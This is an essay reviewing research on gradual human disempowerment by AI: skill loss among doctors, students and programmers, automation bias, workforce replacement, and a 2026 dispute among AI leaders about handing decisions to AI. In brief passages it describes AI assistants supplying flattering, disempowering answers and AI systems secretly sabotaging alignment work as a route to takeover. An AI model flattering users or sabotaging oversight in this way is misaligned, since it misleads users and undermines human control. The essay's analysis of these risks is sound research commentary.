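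Companies use people's preferences to train their models, so this gives some support to Davidson's scenario in which customers prefer flattery and companies supply it. But most users never rate anything, and each rating applied to a whole conversation. The users also didn't see a more careful answer, so they weren't choosing between the two.

Developers train assistants partly with a *preference model*, which scores possible answers. In a further experiment, the researchers tested one on 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, with up to 32 answers to choose from for each. Its choices were about as disempowering as the average answer. Training with such a model would probably not make the problem much worse, but it wouldn't fix it.

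### A rise with several possible causes

In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential for disempowerment became more common over the year, especially from about June 2025, although it stayed below 10%. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in May, but the rise took several months, so the new models can't be the whole explanation. A shift towards personal subjects can't fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within those subjects.

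Better models might have caused part of the rise without any change in how people make decisions. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 300 are complaints about failed tasks and 20 have the potential to disempower someone. If a new model halves the failures, users rate only 850 conversations, and the same 20 make up 2.4% of them, up from 2%.

Users also mentioned personal crises more often. They may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started to use it. Signs of actual harm rose in the summer of 2025 but fell again by the end of the year. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any single cause. The trend is compatible with growing dependence but is weak evidence of it.

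The study also treats every conversation separately, but dependence develops in a person over months or years. A woman who asks Claude about her marriage every night might produce hundreds of conversations that each rate as mild. Someone else might have one severe conversation in a terrible week and never ask again. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and see how well they make decisions without AI.

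## Experiments on skill and judgement with and without AI

Usage records only show what people do when they have AI available. To find out whether a caseworker can still assess a claim alone, researchers have to test her without it. They have run such tests on doctors, programmers, school pupils and thousands of online volunteers. People who let AI supply the answers usually learn less than people who work them out themselves. The evidence that experienced workers lose skills they already have is much weaker.

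### Do experienced doctors get worse?

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics began using an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. They switched it on for some examinations and off for others, depending on the date. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared the examinations doctors did without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those they did without it in the three months after.

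*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports that 19 endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors had 28 years' experience on average, so if AI caused the fall, it weakened a skill they already had.

The study can't establish that AI caused the fall in detection, because the earlier and later patients may have differed in unrecorded ways. More of the later patients were men, who tend to have more adenomas, which makes the fall more striking. On the other hand, Zhou notes that the study doesn't report how long the doctors spent looking, and the number of advanced adenomas they found per examination hardly changed. The researchers told The Hospitalist that detection fell among most of the endoscopists, and fell most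 in centres that had started with high rates. But each doctor did only about 34 of the later examinations, too few to judge individuals, and unusually high rates tend to drop back by chance.

A larger trial in Norway found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

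| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. The estimate for the experienced doctors is precise enough that a lasting decline as large as the one in the Polish study is unlikely, although the two studies counted different growths.

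Both results could be right. The Polish doctors still had AI for some of their examinations and may have got used to relying on it for detection, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline. But the experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the AI even when they had it, perhaps because they ignored it, in which case it would not have weakened their skill.

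The detection rates don't show whether the Polish doctors had become less able to spot adenomas, and so needed practice, or had merely stopped looking so closely, and so needed a reason to pay attention.

### Learning something new with AI

Most other experiments test learners, so they measure whether AI stops people from acquiring a skill. A caseworker who has lost a skill may remember being better at the job and has that experience to build on, while a recruit who never acquired the skill has neither. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current ways of tracking AI adoption mostly measure how people use their existing skills and largely miss whether they are forming new ones.

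In the best-known study of school pupils, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey practised maths in three groups. One group had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, one had a version with teachers' input that gave hints instead of answers, and one had no AI. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those without AI, but 17% lower in a later exam that everyone sat unaided. Those with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher in practice than those without AI and about the same in the exam.

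The chatbot was sometimes wrong, and PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that pupils copied its mistakes and didn't notice that they were learning less. Pupils would still copy from a model that made no mistakes. The experiment covered about 15% of one school's maths curriculum, so it is weak evidence of how using AI for every subject over several years would affect a child. It also gives only modest support for the better tutor, which more than doubled pupils' practice scores but didn't improve their exam results.

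Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar test on 52 adults who already knew how to program. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library that none of them had used before, and half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. In a quiz immediately afterwards, the AI group scored about 4 points lower out of 27, a gap the paper gives as 17%. This is a fairly large effect (0.74 standard deviations), though a sample of 52 is too small to estimate its size precisely. The AI group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks either.

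The widest gap between programmers with and without AI was on quiz questions about finding errors in code. Those without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, and people need that skill to supervise an AI that writes code. The quiz measured what people remembered within the hour, and the assistant was a chatbot. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents, which people can use without stopping to work out what to ask.

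### Fifteen minutes of fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans. In two, people solved fraction problems with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar, and in the third they answered questions about reading passages. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People could skip a problem, but there was no penalty for a wrong answer, so skipping meant giving up.

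| | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The original fractions experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, and people with AI could pass that test by copying. This removed about a quarter of the group without AI and almost nobody from the group with it. When the researchers instead screened people with a test taken without AI, the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

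People don't forget fractions in 15 minutes, and the group without AI had just worked through 11 or 12 problems by hand, so some of the gap may come from that practice rather than from skill the AI group lost. Participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, which gave them little reason to persist once the work became harder. Liu and colleagues don't know whether the effect would last until the next day, or build up in people who use AI all the time.

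Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, tried a similar experiment on 704 people in Britain and found no significant harm. People who had practised with AI got 62% of the unaided test right, and those who had practised alone got 65%. This AI gave only guidance unless someone explicitly asked for the answer, and fewer than 40% did. In Liu and colleagues' repeat of the fractions experiment, 61% used the AI mainly to get answers. The British result doesn't contradict the American one, because it is too imprecise to rule out either no harm or a gap of 6 points.

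Cheating may also hide some of the harm in online experiments. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% and about 25% of the participants told not to use AI used it anyway. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another platform and watched screen recordings to make sure it didn't happen again.

### Ten years of maths homework

Short experiments can't show what happens when millions of students use AI as they please. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 3.2 million records from ALEKS, an online maths platform. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require them to move things on the screen.

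In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, and did not detectably change among the youngest pupils, in fifth grade. Students' speed on supervised placement tests didn't change, which suggests that they hadn't simply become quicker at word problems.

Students did worse on supervised tests. On questions that the platform assigned at random, their odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If they used to get 60% of word problems right, they would now get about 53%. On unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, which is hard to explain without AI.

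This is the best evidence so far that AI is affecting what students learn outside experiments, but it is indirect. The platform doesn't record who used AI, and the practice records and test results come from separate datasets. The estimate of the loss is based on 6,698 answers, and the true fall in the odds could be anywhere from 2% to 44%. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

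### What the brain recordings add

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna of MIT and colleagues, received far more attention than its size justifies. The researchers recorded electrical activity in the brains of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool. In the first three sessions, the ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session, in which ChatGPT users wrote unaided and people who had written unaided used ChatGPT. The effects didn't fully disappear when the ChatGPT users wrote unaided. The researchers called this "cognitive debt".

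Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in a comment on that study, calculate that it needed about 159 people. They found that the paper reports one result about quoting in opposite directions in two places, and doesn't explain how the researchers chose among as many as 1,000 statistical tests. They add that weaker connectivity could reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation rather than less thinking. People who used a search engine quoted their essays as accurately as those who had no tool, which counts against the idea that any outside help builds up a cognitive debt.

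Unsurprisingly, people remember less of an essay they didn't write. To support the dependence account, we would need evidence that they later write or reason worse, and this study provides very little.

### Accepting a wrong answer

People can defer to a machine that is wrong even when they have the knowledge they need, which psychologists call *automation bias*. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested a related danger, that people stop noticing when they don't know something. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked about tiny details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon. They chose questions that the AI they used nearly always got wrong.

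In one experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% when they could consult it. In another, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. Paying people 10 cents for a correct answer and charging them 10 cents for a wrong one made them consult the AI slightly less. Those with AI then got 17% right, still about half as many as those without it. When the AI's answer appeared on the screen automatically, people almost never said "I don't know".

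Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice can't count as sensible delegation because the advice was bad. But the participants didn't know it was bad, and someone whose chatbot is usually right has a fair reason to trust it about a turtle. The experiments show how badly people do when an AI is wrong and nothing warns them. A reviewer looking for the last few mistakes of a good system is in the same situation.

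*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments in which people reading medical images became much less accurate when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In another trial, wrong AI advice misled doctors even though they had been trained to use AI. Sánchez treats these findings as provisional because they come from single studies or weak designs.

### Worse alone, but better with AI

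Patients care about how well doctors perform when using AI. The strongest evidence in AI's favour comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, an AI system estimated each scan's risk, and most scans then needed only one radiologist.

Gommers and colleagues published the trial's final results in January 2026. Sánchez puts them together with the earlier reports:

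| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists also had 44% fewer scans to read. The difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance, but the trial makes it unlikely that AI was missing many more dangerous tumours. The trial didn't measure deaths, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm. It also didn't test whether the radiologists got worse at reading scans without AI.

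In colonoscopy, AI can improve detection while it is on and leave doctors performing worse when it is off. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma by about a fifth. If doctors started at the Polish rate of 28.4%, they would reach about 34% with AI and drop to 22.4% on days without it. The overall detection rate would rise as long as AI was on for more than about half of the examinations.

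However, Budzyń and colleagues asked whether some trials had compared AI with doctors whom AI had already made worse. If so, the extra fifth would apply to the lower rate, and doctors with AI would find adenomas in only 27% of examinations, slightly fewer than before they had it. Zhou thinks this is hard to support without checking how each trial chose its doctors. The possibility is a good reason to record how well people perform before they start using AI.

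In another trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. They scored 76% with it and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Keeping their own judgement made the doctors' diagnoses worse, the same problem that arose with Microsoft's diagnostic system. Automation bias and excessive scepticism can exist in the same profession, and a rule that made doctors more independent would reduce automation bias but worsen the scepticism.

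None of these trials followed reviewers' skills for years, so they don't test whether reviewers who lack practice let more mistakes through even as the AI improves, as the caseworker did in the example.

### Which ways of using AI protected skill

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of their programmers and sorted those who had AI into six patterns.

| What they did | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
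|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began by asking questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had AI find and fix their errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

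The groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approaches, so the more curious or able ones may have chosen the better approaches. Other studies found a similar pattern. In Liu and colleagues' repeat of the fractions experiment, people who used AI for hints later solved 76% of the problems, about the same as people who never had it, while those who used it for answers solved 65%.

When people get help from AI may affect their learning more than how often they get it. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave 124 people logic puzzles and let some of them exchange a small number of points for each hint. Afterwards, all the groups were equally accurate without AI, but those who gave up the fewest points for hints were slower. People who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help improved more, but the number of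 hints they took made no clear difference.

Maier and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence because it randomly assigned people to conditions meant to change how they used AI. After each problem, some participants saw a short message about how much of the work the AI had done and what that meant for their practice. These participants asked for fewer complete answers and got about 66% of the final test right, compared with 60% for the other AI users. The difference only just met the study's threshold for statistical significance. Giving people more points for using less AI didn't help, perhaps because it also discouraged them from asking for useful hints.

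AI that explains can also teach as well as a human. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) tested 274 people on algebra and statistics and found no significant difference in learning gains between hints from ChatGPT and hints from human tutors. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reports that an AI mentor helped disadvantaged students manage their own studying when its rules barred it from giving answers. But Maier and colleagues note that withholding answers can discourage weaker students, and students who want the answers can get them from another chatbot.

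Shen and Tamkin told everyone to finish as quickly as possible, and the programmers who let AI write everything were the fastest of the six groups. A ministry that measures its caseworkers by files per day would push them to rely on AI in the same way, even if the system could explain disability law well.

### What an office can lose when nobody gets worse

Suppose a screening service employs 100 radiologists and cuts their number in line with the 44% fall in readings. The 56 who remain could be as skilled as ever, so testing each of them would not reveal that the service could no longer have two people read every scan. To resume doing so, it would need 44 more radiologists, who take years to train.

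A software team can lose capacity without losing any staff. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) points out that researchers use "cognitive debt" both for a decline in one person's skills and for a team's loss of shared understanding of its own system. Every programmer on a team might pass Shen and Tamkin's quiz even though none of them knows why the AI designed the team's payment system the way it did.

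Conversely, a hospital could let most of its endoscopists rely on AI and still cope if the AI failed, provided it kept a few practised at working without AI and could move patients to them. To test this, researchers would have to switch the AI off for a whole department, as the outage did for the benefits office, and measure how much work the department could still do.

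## Which process comes first and which can be undone

Suppose ten years from now the benefits office has twelve caseworkers instead of forty, and they approve whatever the AI recommends. Perhaps the staff stopped judging claims first, which made it easy to lay most of them off. Or perhaps the ministry cut the staff first, and the twelve who stayed had too many files to judge properly. The ministry should have acted differently in each case, and one kind of damage may be easier to repair than the other.

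### Competing with people who use AI

Dependence could come first if, as Sharma and colleagues expect, people have to compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI working alone. Such a team can win because it is faster, even if its human members have handed over much of their judgement to the AI.

Suppose a town has two local newspapers. At one, reporters write their own articles. At the other, reporters publish AI drafts with few changes, produce five times as many articles for the same money, and win most of the readers and advertising. When the first paper closes, the town is left with news shaped more by what the AI emphasizes than by any reporter's judgment, though every article still carries a journalist's name. The owner may then notice that the journalists hardly change anything and dismiss them too. Sharma and colleagues don't extend their argument to these dismissals,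 but the example shows how dependence could lead to replacement.

Sharma and colleagues also argue that individual losses compound. A reporter who stops covering the courts because an AI told her, wrongly, that readers don't care will lose her contacts there. The next year she will have less to write about, so the AI's advice will look better than it was. They compare this to the way people can "lose themselves" for decades in a relationship.

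The argument holds only if the teams' work differs from what their members would have wanted. If the reporters rewrote each draft until they agreed with it, the faster newspaper could win without anyone losing influence. Sharma and colleagues offer the team stage as a possibility. Their data come mostly from people's private lives, so the argument still needs evidence from workplaces.

### When people stop training for a job

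Replacement, or even the expectation of it, could also come first through the anticipatory disinvestment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. When workers and employers stop investing in skills that AI might take over, they have more reason to invest in AI, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes AI more necessary.

Suppose training as a caseworker costs a student $80,000 in fees and lost earnings, and raises her pay by $10,000 a year. Over a forty-year career she would gain $400,000. If she thinks AI has a 10% chance each year of ending the job, she can expect about ten years in it, worth roughly $100,000, so the training is just worthwhile. If she puts the chance at 15%, she can expect less than seven years, worth about $67,000, and she would do better to study something else.

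If enough students make the same choice, the ministry will struggle to recruit and may buy an AI system that does the job worse than well-trained staff would have.

But shortages also push wages up, which draws people back. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals kept training them, and nearly a decade later the United States was still short of radiologists. Anticipatory disinvestment is most likely where training is long, pay can't rise easily and the forecast is widely believed. A ministry with fixed salary scales fits that description better than a private hospital.

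### Competition as a common cause

Competition could drive both processes. An insurer whose rivals give AI more control can save money by employing fewer people and by having the remaining staff check less of the AI's work, and it may do both in the same year.

Employing people also brings costs that AI doesn't, such as payroll taxes and workplace safety rules. If a claims assessor earns $42,000 and her employer pays another $8,000 in taxes and insurance, a $45,000 AI system is cheaper than employing her, even though it costs more than her salary. Companies can also copy an AI system in minutes, whereas a new assessor needs years of training.

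Each causal order makes different predictions:

| | Dependence first | Replacement first | Competition drives both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Holds up until staff add little, then falls | Falls early, once employers expect AI to do the job | Falls fastest where companies have strong rivals |
| Training | Courses continue, but recruits practise less | Fewer people enrol, even before AI can do the job | Employers cut it to save money |
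| Review habits | People check less while their jobs are secure | Remaining staff check carefully at first | People check less as their workload grows |
| Voting | People with jobs let AI tell them how to vote | People vote to protect jobs, but governments respond less | Parties promise protection, then back AI to keep up with other countries |

The evidence so far doesn't settle which comes first. American employers have hired fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI, while experienced staff have mostly kept theirs, which fits replacement coming first. But programmers who still have jobs approve nearly all their agents' requests, as we would expect if dependence came first. In Denmark, workplaces that encouraged chatbot use cut junior jobs no more than others did. This could reflect anticipatory disinvestment, or it could mean that AI didn't cause the cuts.

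To find out which process comes first, researchers would need several years of records on both hiring and checking from the same workplaces. They could also compare the benefits office with a private insurer that assesses similar medical claims. If the insurer changed much sooner, competition would be the most likely reason. The order may vary between occupations. The predictions about voting are the most speculative.

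### Restoring each office

The ministry could tell the forty caseworkers in the rubber-stamp office to start assessing claims by hand tomorrow. They would be slow and make mistakes, but the older ones would remember enough to teach the recruits. To do the same in the emptied office, the ministry would have to hire new staff, find somebody to train them and be willing to pay for it.

Dependence is therefore easier to undo at first. That advantage shrinks as the caseworkers who learned the job without AI retire, and once they are all gone, both offices have to find teachers elsewhere. Losing them all might take a generation in a profession that people rarely leave, but only a few years in one with high turnover.

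### Is there time to respond?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that a slow problem is less urgent than a fast one. An AI takeover or a coup might not become obvious until it was too late, and whoever was behind it would fight back. Gradual disempowerment would take longer, so people could study it as it happened and respond much better than they could today, perhaps with help from very capable AI. If it threatened everyone, everyone would have a strong reason to stop it. Davidson concludes that most of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait.

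Like Carl Shulman, he doubts that AI would stay slightly untrustworthy long enough to cause a slow decline, because companies would set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person. If those systems secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. He allows that AI might remain somewhere between these two cases.

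Events so far give him some support. In a Harvard lecture reported by The Harvard Crimson, Dean Ball of OpenAI said that people who expect AI to sideline humanity would, five or ten years ago, have predicted that systems as capable as today's would cause far more unemployment and leave people with less power than they now have. Ball admitted that he could still be wrong if companies run by AI begin to outcompete those run by people.

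The main reply to Davidson is that people may notice the problem and still be unable to fix it. Kulveit and colleagues expect that decision-makers who resist the pressure will be replaced by those who give in. They add that AI could give states much more influence over what people believe, which would make it harder for people to organise. The public's ability to correct institutions may also have been declining before AI.

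Time helps only if people notice the problem before they lose the means to respond. If the office loses four caseworkers a year and doesn't replace them, the thirty-two left after two years could still stop payments by striking, but few of them see any reason to. After eight years everyone can see what is happening, but only eight caseworkers are left. The rubber-stamp office keeps all its staff, but each year fewer of them could recognise a bad decision.

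Even if Davidson is right about the rest, some cheap preparation can't wait, such as testing caseworkers before they start using AI and keeping a few experts in practice. Waiting makes more sense for expensive or drastic measures, such as rewriting a constitution, because people will know more later about whether they need them.

### Luddites, farm labourers and screenwriters

Jedlička thinks people would respond long before they had lost everything. He objects that gradual scenarios depict feedback as always making things worse. He also points out that Kulveit and colleagues barely discuss revolt and assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it.

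His examples of resistance include the English textile workers known as Luddites, who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm labourers destroyed threshing machines. He also cites the 2023 strike in which Hollywood writers demanded limits on AI. He thinks resistance could be stronger this time because the workers at risk include highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising.

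Politics might then divide between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost jobs or autonomy. Countries could also take different paths. The European Union's labour protections might soften job losses, for example, and China's government could control how fast companies deploy AI. Jedlička thinks fear of superintelligence could redirect AI development before anyone builds it, a change he calls a "social singularity".

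His historical examples had mixed results. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the textile industry kept mechanising. The farm labourers also faced harsh punishment, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. The screenwriters struck for nearly five months, and the studios agreed not to make them use AI.

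The screenwriters won because the studios needed scripts that only they could supply. Their success is evidence that people can resist AI while employers still need their work, which is a reason to act early. It is weak evidence of what people could achieve once employers no longer need them.

Jedlička warns that a failed revolt could strengthen those in power for decades, and that past societies' success in correcting their course doesn't guarantee that ours will succeed. He also thinks events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. His criticism gives us reason to think a smooth decline is less likely, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed.

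### What Americans fear

Opinion surveys give some idea of who might resist. In June 2026, 71% of US adults expected AI to mean fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024, and only 5% expected more, according to Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people’s jobs than 2 years ago*. Pew's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73% among people under 30, but only from 58% to 63% among those aged 65 and over. Younger people are the ones deciding what to train for, so it is realistic to worry that they will invest less in skills because they expect jobs to disappear.

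Far fewer people fear for their own jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that 27% of workers worry technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. Someone who expects other people to lose their jobs might vote for a tax on AI but has less reason to strike.

Many people worry about dependence too. In May, Rainie and Anderson (2026) surveyed US adults for Elon University's *Human Purpose in Peril*. Of those surveyed, 55% were not confident that people would keep their ability to think critically, while 15% were confident. Among chatbot users, 39% said they were growing too dependent on AI for answers, and 51% at least sometimes felt they were being lazy or taking easy shortcuts.

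These worries haven't stopped people from using AI. The share of adults who had used a chatbot in the past week rose from 52% in early 2025 to 65%, and most people reported good experiences, such as learning something new. Reactance, the urge to resist threats to one's freedom, may not help much here, because a tool that saves effort rarely feels like such a threat.

People resist more readily when they have a definite target. Castro cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community and 77% worried that data centres would raise electricity costs. A data centre has an address and needs planning permission, so opponents know where to protest and whom to lobby, but there is no similar public process for deciding whether caseworkers should read their files.

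Americans also broadly support slowing AI development. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% hold that view, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. However, telling a pollster this requires no sacrifice, and all these surveys cover one country. They suggest that job losses could provoke serious resistance, but give much less reason to expect people to resist convenient uses of AI.

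### Would the cure for one problem cure the other?

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Most proposals for dealing with lost wages would give people shares in AI companies or an income from something like a token tax. Proposals for dealing with lost judgement would have people practise without AI, reserve some decisions for them, or change AI tools to return choices to the user.

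Money makes people a little less dependent. A caseworker with a private income can afford to lose her job, so she can refuse to sign a decision she thinks unjust. But owning shares involves decisions that people can delegate. If people let AI invest for them, as Davidson expects, and also let it cast their shareholder votes, they would own the companies without directing them.

Practice does even less to prevent replacement, because skilled caseworkers can still cost more than an AI system. Their skill would be useful to the public, since a ministry that can assess claims without AI can refuse an AI company's demands when the contract is up for renewal, but the caseworkers gain only if the ministry pays to keep them.

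Reserving decisions for people comes closest to treating both problems, because it gives them jobs and makes them practise, but it is expensive. Suppose each of the forty caseworkers can assess forty files a day with AI but only four by hand, and together they now clear 1,600 a day. If a new law made them assess one file in twenty without AI, those 80 files would take twenty caseworkers and the other 1,520 would take thirty-eight. The ministry would have to hire eighteen more people.

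In a competitive industry, the law would have to bind every company. It would also have to define what counts as a human decision. If it required only a signature, employers would comply by creating more rubber-stamp offices.

Sharma and colleagues want developers to build AI that supports people's autonomy. If a woman asked whether her partner was manipulative, such an AI might help her work out what she wanted from the relationship before offering any verdict. Users may not welcome this, since they rated potentially disempowering conversations more highly than average. Sharma and colleagues think those ratings could reflect short-term preferences or a lasting desire to defer to AI.

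If people want to defer, they will switch to an AI that gives them a direct answer. A ministry could avoid this problem in its own offices by choosing the software its caseworkers use, but it would still have to give them time to think. Better software would not help people who had already lost their jobs.

### The dispute between AI leaders

In both accounts, people lose control without choosing to. In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued over whether humanity should deliberately hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Mills reported that some Anthropic employees favoured this, and also quoted rivals who rejected it. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future and, according to Castro, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

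Mills based the account of Amodei's views partly on Amodei's past remarks. In a February interview, Amodei said that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. His 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" suggested that an economy could have AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. But he had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

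In his reply, Amodei said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also said it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, either to limit job disruption or to prevent AI from developing more powerful systems on its own. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Axios stood by its reporting. The next day, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with Amodei.

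Observers disagreed about whether to believe him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the reply consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Williams thought it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supported a handover, and pointed to more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

Amodei's complaint about slogans is fair, but it also applies to his own company. Anthropic and its rivals all sell systems that do more and more of people's work, and all have a commercial reason to reassure the public. Mowshowitz thinks none of them has a stable alternative to a handover, and that the only plan he knows of that would be better than a handover is not to build superintelligence.

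Teslo asks how most of humanity would consent to a handover. A deliberate handover would at least give people something to vote on, unlike either slow process. A parliament could let AI decide benefit claims for five years and require a new vote to continue. But if no caseworkers had kept deciding claims during that time, the members voting in the fifth year would have little choice but to renew.
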